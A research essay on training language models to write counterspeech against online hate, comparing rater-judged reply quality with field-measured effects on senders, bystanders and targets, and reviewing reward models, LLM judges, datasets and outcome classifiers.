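# When the judged quality of a reply diverges from its effect on the people who receive it

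## Counterspeech and the two ways of scoring a reply

Counterspeech is a direct reply to a hateful post, meant to make the post's author or readers reconsider. Volunteers and campaign groups have written such replies for years, and language models can now write them in almost any quantity. Getting a model to write them well requires a way to score its replies. One way is to show a reply to a reader and ask how good it is. This gives the reply's judged quality, which is largely what developers train language models on. Another is to send the reply and compare what people do next with what similar people do when they receive no reply, which gives its measured effect.

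*Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) gives this post as an example of abuse: "Immigrants are invading and stealing our resources." One possible reply is a short warning that would fit any hateful post: "Posts like this are public and they last. An employer may read it one day." Another is an appeal to empathy that fits only this post: "It sounds as if you're worried there won't be enough to go round. Plenty of the families you mean lie awake over the same thing, and it hurts them to read that they're thieves."

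Most readers would probably say the appeal to empathy is better written, because it is kind and responds to what the author wrote. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) list politeness, truthfulness and relevance to the thread among the properties of good counterspeech, and a message that fits every thread is bound to do badly on relevance. Readers have much less basis for judging which reply makes the author more likely to delete the post, or less likely to write another next week. The warning might work better because it concerns the author's own job, the appeal might come across as a lecture or as machine-written, or neither might have any effect. Intuition is a poor guide to these effects. In a test on Twitter/X, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) found that tailored replies from a language model may backfire,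 as they report in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*.

### Definitions and strategies

Most definitions of counterspeech agree on its form, a direct response, and differ a little over its aim. Buerger (2024), in *Counterspeech*, a literature review for the Dangerous Speech Project, describes people who answer hateful speech to refute or undermine it. Bär and colleagues stress getting the author to reconsider, and Chung and colleagues add support for the people under attack. These differences matter when scoring a reply. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) gives "Refugees are welcome here" as an example of a supportive reply. That message may succeed in supporting the people under attack even if the author of the hateful post ignores it, and a count of deleted posts would miss this effect.

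Researchers also sort replies by strategy. Susan Benesch and colleagues distinguished eight types on Twitter in 2016, and many later lists adapt theirs. *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger, 2025) lists 25. Five strategies matter most for what follows.

- **Empathy** reminds the author that the post hurts real people. Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, told authors, for instance, that African Americans find it painful to read such language.
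- **Warning of consequences** points to what the post may cost its author. In the same experiment the warning was a reminder that friends and family could see the tweet.
- **Humour** tries to take the heat out of the exchange. Hangartner and colleagues sent a picture of an animal with a caption asking the author to stop tweeting.
- **Perspective-taking** asks the author to imagine the position of the people under attack. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, also tried an analogical version, which asks authors to recall being attacked online themselves.
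- **Correcting facts** answers the claim in the post, for instance by citing studies of what migrants pay in taxes and receive in benefits.

Each of these labels covers a range of messages. Schirch and colleagues complain that papers on "empathy" often don't make clear whether the empathy is for the victims or for the person who wrote the post. Gennaro and colleagues describe the empathy messages of 2021 as "perspective-getting", meaning that the post's author hears about a minority's experience without having to imagine it. Warnings vary even more. Hangartner and colleagues mentioned friends and family, Bär and colleagues mentioned job prospects and legal trouble, and the example warning in Chung and colleagues' review describes the police knocking on the door. That example is close to a threat, which Benesch and colleagues advise against, according to the survey *NLP for Counterspeech against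 Hate* (2024). So when two experiments give different results on whether warnings work, the reason may be that they tested different messages.

Beliefs about which replies work can shape training data before anyone measures the effects of those replies. *CrowdCounter* (2024), a dataset in which annotators wrote replies of set types, leaves out factual correction because the researchers doubted that it was very effective.

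### How preferences become a training signal

Preference optimisation means training a model to produce the replies that judges prefer. Lambert (2025) describes the standard recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Annotators, whom the developer pays or recruits, then see a prompt and two candidate replies and mark the one they prefer. For counterspeech, the prompt would be the hateful post with an instruction to answer it. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the model whose recipe others copied.

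Annotators cannot read everything a model writes during training, so the developer builds a stand-in for them, the reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a reply into a single number, the reward r. To connect that number with the annotators' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. For replies A and B to the same post it gives

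P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a gap of one point means 73%, and a gap of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices that annotators actually made, by minimising for each pair

loss = −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

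Suppose an annotator chose the appeal to empathy over the warning. If the reward model scores the appeal one point higher, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores the appeal one point lower, the loss is about 1.31, and the next adjustment moves the scores towards the annotator's ranking.

The language model now writes replies to a further set of posts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. The developer's objective is to find the model π that maximises

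average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where x is the post, y the reply and π₀ the model at the start of this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that π gives to possible replies have drifted from those of π₀. The developer sets β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to where it began. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons and will be wrong about some unfamiliar text, which a model in pursuit of reward will tend to find. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the pairs, but they start from the same kind of data.

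That data consists of a post, two replies and a label showing which reply was preferred. The formula includes the recipient's later behavior only if someone adds it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the environment, and the learner must then respond to the change. In the usual set-up for language models, the episode ends when the reply is complete and the next prompt comes from a dataset, so the author of the hateful post never receives the reply during training.

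A developer could mark as "chosen" whichever reply led the post's author to delete it, since the mathematics places no condition on where the mark comes from. But an annotator can read both replies to a post, whereas its author ordinarily receives only one, and nobody can observe what that author would have done on receiving the other. Estimating the difference between the replies' effects therefore requires many authors, in groups that are similar at the start.

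### How a field experiment measures an effect

A field experiment created such groups by random assignment. Hangartner and colleagues searched Twitter for racist and xenophobic posts in English and checked them by hand. Each user who had written one had a 20% chance each of receiving an empathy message, a warning or a humorous reply, and a 40% chance of being in the control group, which received no reply. The replies came within 24 hours from neutral-looking accounts run by humans, and the researchers followed the users for four weeks. Their analysis covers 1,350 people.

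The control group is needed because people delete posts anyway. In the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, 5.1% of authors in the control group deleted the hateful post without any prompting, and in that of Bär and colleagues about 7.1% did. Anyone who simply counted deletions after a reply would credit the reply with all of these. Random assignment means that the groups differ at the outset only by chance, in temper or follower count or anything else, so the effect of a reply can be estimated as

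average outcome among those assigned the reply − average outcome in the control group

This protection holds only if the groups stay as they were randomly assigned. In the 2021 experiment, 74 authors, 5.5% of the sample, deleted their posts after the eligibility check but before any reply could be sent. Excluding such people can bias the comparison. Suppose a reply has no effect, and ten authors in each of two groups of 100 delete their posts, including five in each group who do so too early to have seen a reply. A researcher who drops those five from the reply group alone will count five deletions among 95 people there, against ten among 100 in the control group, and the reply will look harmful. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by comparing people according to the group they were assigned to, whether or not the reply reached them. It somewhat dilutes the measured effect, because a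 few people in the reply group never got a reply.

Hangartner and colleagues had to exclude 230 accounts that went private or that Twitter suspended after the replies went out. They checked that these losses were spread evenly across the groups, which makes the exclusion less worrying.

Three outcomes recur in these studies: deletion of the original post, the number of hateful posts its author writes afterwards, and the toxicity of the author's later language. Bär and colleagues tracked all three for two weeks. They used Twitter/X's own interface to confirm that the author, not the platform, had removed the post. They counted hateful posts by running up to 100 of each author's later messages through a classifier, and measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google tool that scores text from 0 to 1. Deletion can be observed directly, but the other two outcomes depend on how software classifies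 or scores the author's later posts, so measuring them still involves some judgement, though not of the reply.

Bär and colleagues did not rely on a survey, though it would have been far cheaper, because people who say they are willing to behave civilly do not necessarily do so (the "intention-behavior gap").

### Who judges, and who is affected

In counterspeech research, the judge of a reply's quality is usually an outside annotator who took no part in the conversation. Cima and colleagues recruited crowdworkers to rate how adequate and how persuasive replies seemed. *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) asked crowdworkers how far a reply would convince the author of an offensive comment. Their answers are outsiders' predictions and do not measure the reply's actual effect.

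The recipient of a reply can also judge it, as chatbot users do when they give a thumbs-up to an answer they asked for. The author of a hateful post did not ask for a reply and may well resent one, so satisfied chatbot users are a weak guide to what that author would think.

Older automated judges measure how much a reply overlaps with a reference text. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) compared four such measures with the average ratings of 26 annotators and found no statistically significant correspondence. Language models do better as judges, but *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) cautions that most studies report correlation with human ratings, which is weaker than agreement. If one judge always scores replies two points higher than another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. Models may also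 favour certain kinds of reply. In *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation* (2024), where the model and annotators disagreed over human-written reference replies, the model seemed to favour longer, more detailed ones and the annotators shorter, more direct ones. Such a preference could determine which of the two replies imagined at the start scores higher.

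The term "measured effect" is also incomplete unless it specifies whose behaviour changed. Counterspeech can affect the sender of the hateful post, the bystanders who read the exchange, and the targets it attacks. Chung and colleagues note that counterspeakers more often hope to reach bystanders than senders. Gennaro and colleagues measured the two separately, using deletions and later posts for senders, and likes and retweets of the hateful post for bystanders. The separation is imperfect because the researchers counted likes and retweets as zero once a sender had deleted the post.

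The same strategy can help one party and fail with another. Chung and colleagues cite an experiment by Carthy and Sarma in which correcting false claims left participants more ready to see violence as legitimate. They also cite work by Obermaier and colleagues in which factual correction supported the victims of hate speech and made them less likely to hate back. Both results could be right, so we can't draw conclusions about senders from a finding about targets. Nor can we infer what a recipient will think from an annotator's approval.

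Rogers observes in *Automatically Generating Counter-Speech* that most assessments of model-written counterspeech measure only the quality of the writing. No study appears to have collected quality ratings and measured field effects for the same replies, so the case that the two diverge rests mostly on comparisons between separate studies, which used different posts, wording and judges.

Developers choosing a training target under these conditions have three options. They can train on judged quality if they think people's considered approval is the best available standard for a reply, whatever its recipient does next. They can train on measured or predicted effect if they think a reply meant to change behaviour should be scored by whether it does. *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (Hong and Blanco, 2024) takes this second approach, using predicted conversation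 outcomes. Or they can use both scores in different roles, for example by letting judges rule out unacceptable replies and using field results to choose among the rest.

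## The case for training on judged quality

Preference optimisation needs scores for tens of thousands of replies, and only judgement can readily supply that many. Suppose 7% of senders delete a hateful post without prompting, roughly the rate in the control group of Bär and colleagues, and a developer wants to know whether a certain reply raises this to 10%. An experiment would need about 1,350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. After weeks of work, the developer would have a single comparison, between one kind of reply and silence. An annotator can compare two replies in about a minute, and a language model can do it in seconds.

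A field experiment also exposes real people to its bad replies. The senders have not agreed to take part, and a reply that inflames them does so in public, where targets and bystanders may be reading. With ratings, a developer can discard a bad reply before anyone outside the project sees it. The work is still hard on annotators, who read hate speech for hours, and this is one reason researchers want language models to do it instead.

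Ratings can also reward qualities that behavioural measures miss. A reply that falsely tells the sender the police have logged the post might well get the post deleted. A count of deletions would score it as a success, whereas a judge who checks the claim can mark it down as a lie. Raters can also judge whether a reply represents the targeted group, such as Muslims or disabled people, in a way its members recognise, which the sender's later behaviour would not reveal. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* describes a system that draws its facts from about 32,800 documents published by the United Nations and European Union bodies. People who identify with a targeted group and people who don't both rated replies defending that group. Their ratings differed, and adding the documents narrowed the gap but did not close it.

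### Collections of replies and the CSEval scale

People judge replies before any scoring begins, when they choose which ones to write or keep. For CONAN, a multilingual collection from 2019, staff of non-governmental organisations wrote the replies. MultiCONAN (2021) contains 5,003 English pairs of hateful post and reply, covering several target groups. A language model drafted candidates, which experts then filtered and corrected. *Beyond automation* (Cosola, Paciello and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, cites a fall in expert time from about 480 seconds per pair when writing from scratch to between 49 and 76 with this method. For Benchmark-Reddit, crowdworkers wrote interventions for hateful conversations taken from Reddit. A model trained to imitate any of these collections learns what its contributors considered a proper answer.

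Scoring needs explicit criteria. Jones, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models*, took five from the guidelines of organisations that specialise in this work. The most widely used expert ratings now come from Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *CSEval*. They sampled about 2,000 hateful posts from IntentCONAN, a collection by Gupta, Desai and colleagues (2023), in *Counterspeeches up my sleeve!*, and had five systems answer them, which produced 7,926 replies. Five annotators with a research background in hate speech scored the replies on four dimensions:

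- **Relevance** (1 to 5): whether the reply addresses the post's central theme.
- **Coherence** (1 to 5): whether it offers specific, logical arguments against the prejudice in the post.
- **Aggressiveness** (1 to 5, lower is better): how confrontational or abusive it is.
- **Suitableness** (1 to 3): whether someone could post it as it stands, given its stance and likely impact on the listener.

One set of replies answers a claim that Black people are in the country illegally and cannot work. A reply that separates legal status from race and cites employment figures scored 4.6 for relevance, 4.8 for coherence, 1.5 for aggressiveness and the full 3 for suitableness. A general appeal to empathy and shared humanity was just as coherent and gentler still, at 1.1 for aggressiveness, but scored only 1.4 for relevance and 1.5 for suitableness. A third reply called the sender's statement "blatantly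 racist and ignorant" and scored 4.5 for aggressiveness and 1 for suitableness. To get a single number, Hengle and colleagues flip the aggressiveness score, stretch suitableness to five points and take the mean:

quality = [relevance + (6 − aggressiveness) + coherence + (2 × suitableness − 1)] / 4

The factual reply scores 4.7, the appeal to empathy 3.3 and the insult 2.0. Most people would probably agree with that ranking, and a model trained on such scores would learn to write specific, civil replies.

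Agreement among the expert annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.47 in the first round. After they discussed their disagreements, it rose to 0.68 on a fresh sample. The annotators still disagreed most about suitableness. In the final round each annotator worked alone on a separate set, so most of the scores represent one person's opinion.

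### Systems trained on preferences

CoARL, a system from an overlapping team, follows the standard recipe but uses classifiers instead of annotators. In *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF*, Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024) first trained a language model to explain hateful posts, including their intent, their target and the harm they do. They then used 13,952 examples to teach it to write four types of reply (positive, informative, questioning and denouncing). The examples already reflect views about quality, since the team dropped humour as too subjective and often offensive, and raised the average length from 26 to 41 tokens (word fragments) because they considered longer replies more thorough.

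In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded replies according to three classifiers:

r = [(1 − stance)/2 + argument quality + (1 − toxicity)] / 3

Stance runs from −1, for a reply that opposes the post, to 1, for one that supports it, while argument quality and toxicity run from 0 to 1. A reply with a stance of −0.5, an argument quality of 0.8 and a toxicity of 0.1 earns 0.82. This stage cut average toxicity from 0.101 to 0.067 but barely changed argument quality, which rose from 0.815 to 0.824. The difference was larger in human judgments than in the classifier's scores. A panel of 35 specialists in language technology and social science preferred the final model's arguments to the earlier version's 81% of the time and to GPT-3.5's 62% of the time.

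The panel's verdict is better evidence than the classifiers' scores, because stance and argument-quality classifiers of this kind correlate only weakly with expert ratings. In CSEval, no such correlation exceeded 0.14. Hengle and colleagues also acknowledge that CoARL does not account for escalation after the reply.

Preference pairs can be weak too. The shared task in *The First Workshop on Multilingual Counterspeech Generation at COLING 2025* (2025) invited teams to generate replies to hateful posts in Basque, English, Italian and Spanish. The organisers ranked the entries mainly by scores from JudgeLM, a language model built for judging. Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, entered a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model. They took their "chosen" replies from the task's reference answers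 and had GPT-4o write the "rejected" ones, each a sentence or two in support of the hateful post. Such pairs train a model to take the right side, which it could presumably do already, but teach it little about what separates a good reply from a mediocre one.

The results were mixed. After preference training, the base model's JudgeLM score rose from 965.5 to 1,191 in English and from 830 to 1,004 in Italian. It rose slightly in Basque and fell slightly in Spanish. The replies also grew longer in all four languages, by about 40% in English, so part of the gain may come from the judge scoring longer replies higher. Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a reply stating that "the majority of ISIS are not Muslims", which is false on any ordinary reading. The reply rebuts the post more directly than the one it replaced. But truthfulness was supposed to be one of the advantages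 of training on judgement, and that requires somebody to check the facts.

### How closely language models match expert judges

The approach depends on how well a model can stand in for the experts during training. Early results looked good. In CSEval, GPT-4 was given a prompt tuned on expert ratings, and the rank correlations between its scores and the experts' were 0.69 for relevance, 0.60 for coherence, 0.57 for suitableness and 0.45 for aggressiveness.

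*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (November 2026) set a harder test. Twelve open-weight models with between 7 and 141 billion parameters judged 1,400 human-written replies from CSEval to 1,056 hateful posts. They judged the replies on each dimension under three styles of prompt: a bare definition, a definition with examples, and a definition broken down into questions. This gave 144 configurations for each way of judging.

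In the pointwise setting, a model scored one reply at a time. In the pairwise setting, it compared two replies and chose A, B or tie. Some pairs answered the same post (454 comparisons), while others used the same strategy to answer different posts about the same group (7,047). The experts had never compared pairs, so the researchers derived the correct answer from the expert scores of the two replies.

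They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges would agree on half the cases by chance but actually agree on 60%, kappa is 0.2. For single scores, the researchers used a weighted version that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. They also reported Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation that compares only the order of the replies. The table gives the highest value any configuration reached, so it makes the models look better than they typically were.

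| Dimension | Single reply, κ | Single reply, ρ | Two replies to the same post, κ | Replies to different posts, κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Coherence | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Suitableness | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Results were best for coherence, and the top models could roughly rank replies by coherence or aggressiveness. They did no better than chance on suitableness, whether they were scoring single replies or choosing between replies to the same post. Suitableness is the dimension closest to what developers most want to know, which is whether a reply is fit to send.

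More elaborate prompts did not reliably help. Larger models were somewhat better at comparing pairs, but not significantly better at scoring single replies. Four of the twelve models gave every reply a score of 1 in almost every configuration, which may be partly because the set-up allowed them to output only a number. Converting single scores into pairwise choices sometimes worked better than asking for the choice directly. This raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.35 when Qwen 2.5 72B judged the coherence of replies to the same post.

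There are three reasons to read the low figures with care. First, the expert scores look odd. About 95% of these human-written replies got a 1 or a 2 for coherence, whereas the two human-written examples printed in *CSEval* got a 4 and a 5. If the released data code the scores differently from the paper, that would lower kappa for single replies but would not affect the rank correlations or pairwise results. Second, in the earlier test GPT-4 ranked the output of systems as far apart as a small 2020-era chatbot and GPT-4 itself, which is easier than ranking replies of similar quality. Mistral, an open model, reached 0.30 on suitableness in that test without special prompting. Third, the November study left out closed models, and the twelve it tested date from early 2025 or before, so it does not show the limit of what the best current models could do.

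Its most useful finding for developers is that the models agreed with one another far more than with the experts. On the coherence of replies to the same post, OLMo 2 32B reached a kappa of 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 with the experts. On suitableness, it reached 0.75 with Qwen 2.5 72B but never more than 0.04 with the experts. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that they are right, though it is a common check. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), for example, scores multilingual replies with three models of eight or nine billion parameters and justifies using them by their good agreement with one another. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, is among the four that gave nearly everything a 1 in the November study, though with a different prompt. Shared biases can also favour the wrong replies. Cosola and colleagues cite work in which JudgeLM often scored machine-written replies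 above ones that people had edited or preferred.

### Approval from experts and effects on senders

A better automated judge would solve the problem of standing in for experts, but it would not show whether the experts' scores are related to what senders do. CSEval partly builds that relationship into its definitions, where a lower aggressiveness score means a less aggressive "and hence more effective" reply. This is a hypothesis about senders, and a judge that matched the experts perfectly would reproduce it without testing it.

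Nor does a strong correlation in the first step carry over to the second. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.6 with the experts', and the experts' scores correlate at 0.3 with the replies' true effects. The correlation between the judge's scores and the effects can then lie anywhere within

(0.6 × 0.3) ± √[(1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.3²)]

or from about −0.58 to 0.94. Only data on effects can narrow that range.

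Data on the effects of counterspeech are scarce, and this is the main objection to training on judged quality. Cosola and colleagues reviewed 45 studies and name three that assessed counterspeech in real-world settings. Most of the rest relied on measures of the text or on ratings, including crowdworkers' ratings of how persuasive tailored replies seem. Hong and colleagues had made much the same complaint in 2024, in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*. If the purpose of counterspeech is to reduce hate, researchers who seldom measure hate afterwards cannot tell whether their models are improving.

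A defender of judged quality can accept all of this and still argue that a reply can succeed without moving the person it answers. Someone who hears a slur at a public meeting and calmly contradicts it has done something worthwhile even if the speaker shrugs, because they have told the truth and treated people with respect. Whoever sends a reply, or builds a model to send it, is responsible for those things in a way they are not for a stranger's next post. The people under attack may also feel less alone, and others in the room know that somebody objected. These last two benefits are effects on targets and bystanders, which an experiment could look for, whereas the argument from honesty and respect needs no evidence about behaviour.

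That part of the argument supports refusing to send a false or abusive reply much better than it supports preferring a reply that scores 4.6 to one that scores 4.2 when both are true and civil. Preference optimisation keeps pushing for the higher score anyway. The argument is also stronger when a reply has no effect than when it does harm. If a truthful, courteous reply leads its recipient to post more abuse, it harms the people it was meant to defend, and that harm has to be weighed against the reply's good qualities.

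## The case for training on the replies' effects

People who would train on effects start from the possibility that a reply judged to be good can have a bad effect. *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2023) gives an exchange from Reddit in which one user describes feminism as a hate group. Another objects that most feminists are fine and asks how anyone can use so strong a term. An annotator would probably approve of that reply, but the next comment calls the objector a liar and adds a misogynistic slur, leaving the thread nastier than it was before the objection.

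On this view, people write counterspeech to change what happens next, so a score should record what does happen. Politeness and good arguments are means to that end, and whether they work is an empirical question. Yu and colleagues accordingly call an outcome civil if the conversation after the reply is mostly civil, however rude or illogical the reply was. They also note that earlier work on counterspeech assumed that answering hate reduces it, and they knew of no strong evidence for this.

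Hong and Blanco add a practical argument. Counterspeakers report that they can't tell what impact a reply will have, and an expert who writes a rating scale has much the same difficulty. A scale like CSEval's has to name the important qualities in advance. If a developer instead collects replies that preceded good outcomes, a model trained on them could learn whatever they have in common, including features nobody thought to list.

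### Scoring a conversation

To train on what happens next, a developer has to turn a conversation into a number. Hong and Blanco use a formula from Yu and colleagues, which gives the conversation after a reply an incivility score:

S = αU − (1 − α)C

To get U, take the number of uncivil comments each person wrote after the reply, take its square root, and add up the results. C is the same sum for civil comments. A higher score is worse, and α sets how much weight uncivil comments carry. Take α = 0.8 and a conversation of five uncivil comments and no civil ones:

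- If five people wrote one each, U = 5 × √1 = 5 and S = 4.0.
- If two people wrote them, three and two, U = √3 + √2 ≈ 3.15 and S ≈ 2.5.
- If one person wrote all five, U = √5 ≈ 2.24 and S ≈ 1.8.

The square root gives less weight to repeat comments because Yu and colleagues consider a reply that draws in many hostile people more divisive than one that keeps a single person ranting. A simpler measure, the percentage of uncivil comments, would be 100% in all three cases.

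With α at 0.8, it takes civil comments from four different people to cancel one uncivil comment. Yu and colleagues think this ratio should depend on how much incivility a platform will tolerate. So this score also contains a value judgement, though about conversations rather than the wording of replies.

To test the formula, two research assistants read 240 pairs of conversations and picked the more uncivil one in each. They agreed with each other on 194 pairs, and the formula matched their choice on 183 of those (94%), compared with 172 for the percentage of uncivil comments. The test left out the hardest cases, since it excluded pairs on which the assistants disagreed. *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility* (Yu, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) later gave extra credit for friendly behaviour such as positivity or empathy, but this barely changed agreement with human judges (kappa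 was 0.68 with the extra credit and 0.67 without).

The formula's treatment of silence is more troubling, because a reply that ends the exchange scores worse than one that draws a single civil comment. If nobody comments after a reply, S is 0. Yu and colleagues sorted replies into low incivility (the best quarter), medium (the middle half) and high (the worst quarter), and a score of 0 falls in the medium band. A single civil comment gives −0.2, which is just enough for the low band. In the 2024 corpus, 92% of the replies in the medium band had no conversation after them. Silence might mean that the sender reconsidered, or that everyone had lost interest. The formula can't distinguish these cases, but a field experiment could do so by looking at the sender's later posts.

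### Predicting the outcome from the text

A newly generated reply has no follow-up conversation to score. Hong and Blanco considered it difficult and arguably unethical to post generated replies on social media just to see what followed, so they trained two classifiers on real Reddit conversations to predict the outcomes. One reads a hateful comment and a reply and predicts whether the conversation that follows will have low, medium or high incivility. The other predicts whether the person who posted the hateful comment will return and, if so, whether they will post another one.

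Neither classifier is very accurate. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (how often a prediction of some outcome is right) with recall (the share of cases of that outcome that the classifier finds), and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The incivility classifier scored 0.46 overall, compared with 0.32 for always guessing "medium". When it predicted low incivility, it was right 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guesses, since roughly a quarter of conversations fall in the low band.

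Hong and Blanco argue that this is enough for comparing two replies, and cite F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.75 for telling better replies from worse. Those figures come from Yu and colleagues, whose model sorted only replies from the two ends of the scale. It scored 0.75 on the top and bottom 5% and 0.66 on the top and bottom 20%. Most of those replies answered different posts, but a training signal has to rank replies to the same post.

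This difference matters because much of the predictive power seems to come from the hateful comment. In the same study, a basic classifier scored 0.42 when given only that comment, 0.44 when given only the reply, and 0.46 when given both. A model can predict fairly well by learning which comments start fights, but that doesn't help it choose a reply to a particular comment.

Yu and colleagues examined 200 of their best model's mistakes. In 18% of them, an uncivil reply had preceded a conversation with little incivility, and in 16% a civil reply had preceded a conversation with a lot. These errors suggest that the model partly reproduces the intuition it was supposed to replace, that polite replies go well and rude ones go badly.

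### Four ways to aim a model at a predicted outcome

Hong and Blanco tested four methods on Llama 2 7B, a small chat model from 2023, using 2,843 examples from Benchmark-Reddit. The simplest method was to prompt the model for a reply that could lead to low incivility. With this prompt, the share of replies that the classifier predicted would have that outcome rose from 23% to 54%. In generate-and-select, the model writes several candidates, and the classifier picks the one it labels low-incivility with the most confidence. With ten candidates and the same prompt, the share reached 86%.

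Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it to imitate examples. Hong and Blanco used CONAN and other existing collections, and also tried real Reddit replies that had preceded low-incivility conversations. The version trained on the Reddit replies learned from actual rather than predicted outcomes, yet its share was only 18%, below that of the untrained model. One possible reason is that a model trained by imitation sees successes without failures to compare them with, so it mostly learns how people write on Reddit.

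The fourth method was reinforcement learning, which follows the recipe for preference optimisation with a different source of reward:

R = r − β × KL

Here r is 2 if the classifier predicts low incivility, 1 for medium and 0 for high. The second term again penalises drift from the original model, with β starting at 0.1. If the classifier predicts low incivility and the KL is 4, the reward is 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6. The trained model reached 77%. It also reached 71% on the other target, a non-hateful return by the sender, compared with 62% for the model that Hong and Blanco had trained for that target.

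Two graduate assistants then rated 50 replies from each of three methods, without knowing which method produced them. They judged whether each reply suited the setting, was relevant, and was likely to be effective, meaning it would stop the spread of hate and encourage constructive conversation.

| Source of replies | Predicted civil outcome | Rated effective | Rated suitable | Rated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
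| Prompting, best of ten | 86% | 54% | 50% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning on CONAN | 23% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 72% | 74% | 76% |
| Human-written reference replies | 27% | not rated | not rated | not rated |

The classifier ranks prompting first and fine-tuning on CONAN last, and the annotators reverse that order. Part of the reason is that prompting often produced essays, letters or scripts with several speakers. One answer to a transphobic comment has a title and an introduction, and greets "fellow Redditors". The annotators considered half of the prompted replies unsuitable, but the classifier predicted civil outcomes for about 93% of them (the 86% figure counts refusals as failures). If the 50 rated replies were typical, at least four in ten prompted replies passed the classifier but were unsuitable by the annotators' standards. The classifier was trained on ordinary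 Reddit comments, which probably included very few essays.

Reinforcement learning produced replies in a more usable form, but some were very general. The annotators liked one that told the sender that everyone deserves respect and dignity and that offensive language can cause harm, though it would fit almost any hateful post.

Nobody posted the replies, so the first column of the table holds predictions from a weak classifier, and the table can't show whether judged quality diverges from effect. The same classifier also picked the winners in the top row and supplied the reward in the third. Selecting replies by a score raises that score even when it predicts nothing. If a classifier approved 23% of replies at random, a set of ten would contain at least one approved reply 93% of the time.

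The ratings are weak evidence as well. The assistants initially agreed on effectiveness in 64% of cases. If each had said yes about 69% of the time, the rate in the final labels, they would have agreed in 57% of cases by chance, which puts kappa at only about 0.16. The gap between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is four replies out of 50 and could easily be luck. The gap between fine-tuning and prompting is 13 replies, which is harder to dismiss. Even so, the table compares a forecast made by software with one made by people, and only field data could show which is more accurate.

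### Which replies senders came back to

In a later study, *Echoes of Discord*, the same research group (Song, Perez and colleagues, 2025) built ReEco, a collection of 5,723 pairs of hateful comments and counterspeech replies from 42 Reddit communities, and recorded what the hateful commenter did next. The commenter did not return to the conversation in 33% of pairs, returned with another hateful comment in 20%, and returned with a comment that was not hateful in 47%. The share of hateful returns was 15% in discussion forums and 27% in meme forums.

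Song and colleagues dropped every pair in which nobody commented after the counterspeech, because such threads may have run out of things to discuss. The 33% is therefore the share of senders who stayed away while others kept talking, and it excludes replies that silenced everyone. They also labelled a comment hateful only if all three of their classifiers agreed, whereas Yu and colleagues labelled a comment uncivil if even one of three did. Some of the 47% would probably count as hateful under the looser rule.

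Replies that drew the sender back contained more second-person pronouns, more words of uncertainty and more negative emotion. Senders tended not to return after replies with more positive words. When senders did return, the replies that preceded a hateful comment contained more exclamations, aggressive words and words about causes, while those that preceded a non-hateful comment contained more words of respect and longing. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern for whole conversations, where longer replies, negations, questions, "you" and words of disgust were associated with more incivility. Length may not matter everywhere, since *Corrective or Backfire* (2024), a study of replies to misinformation on Twitter, found that corrective replies and replies that backfired were both about 23 words long.

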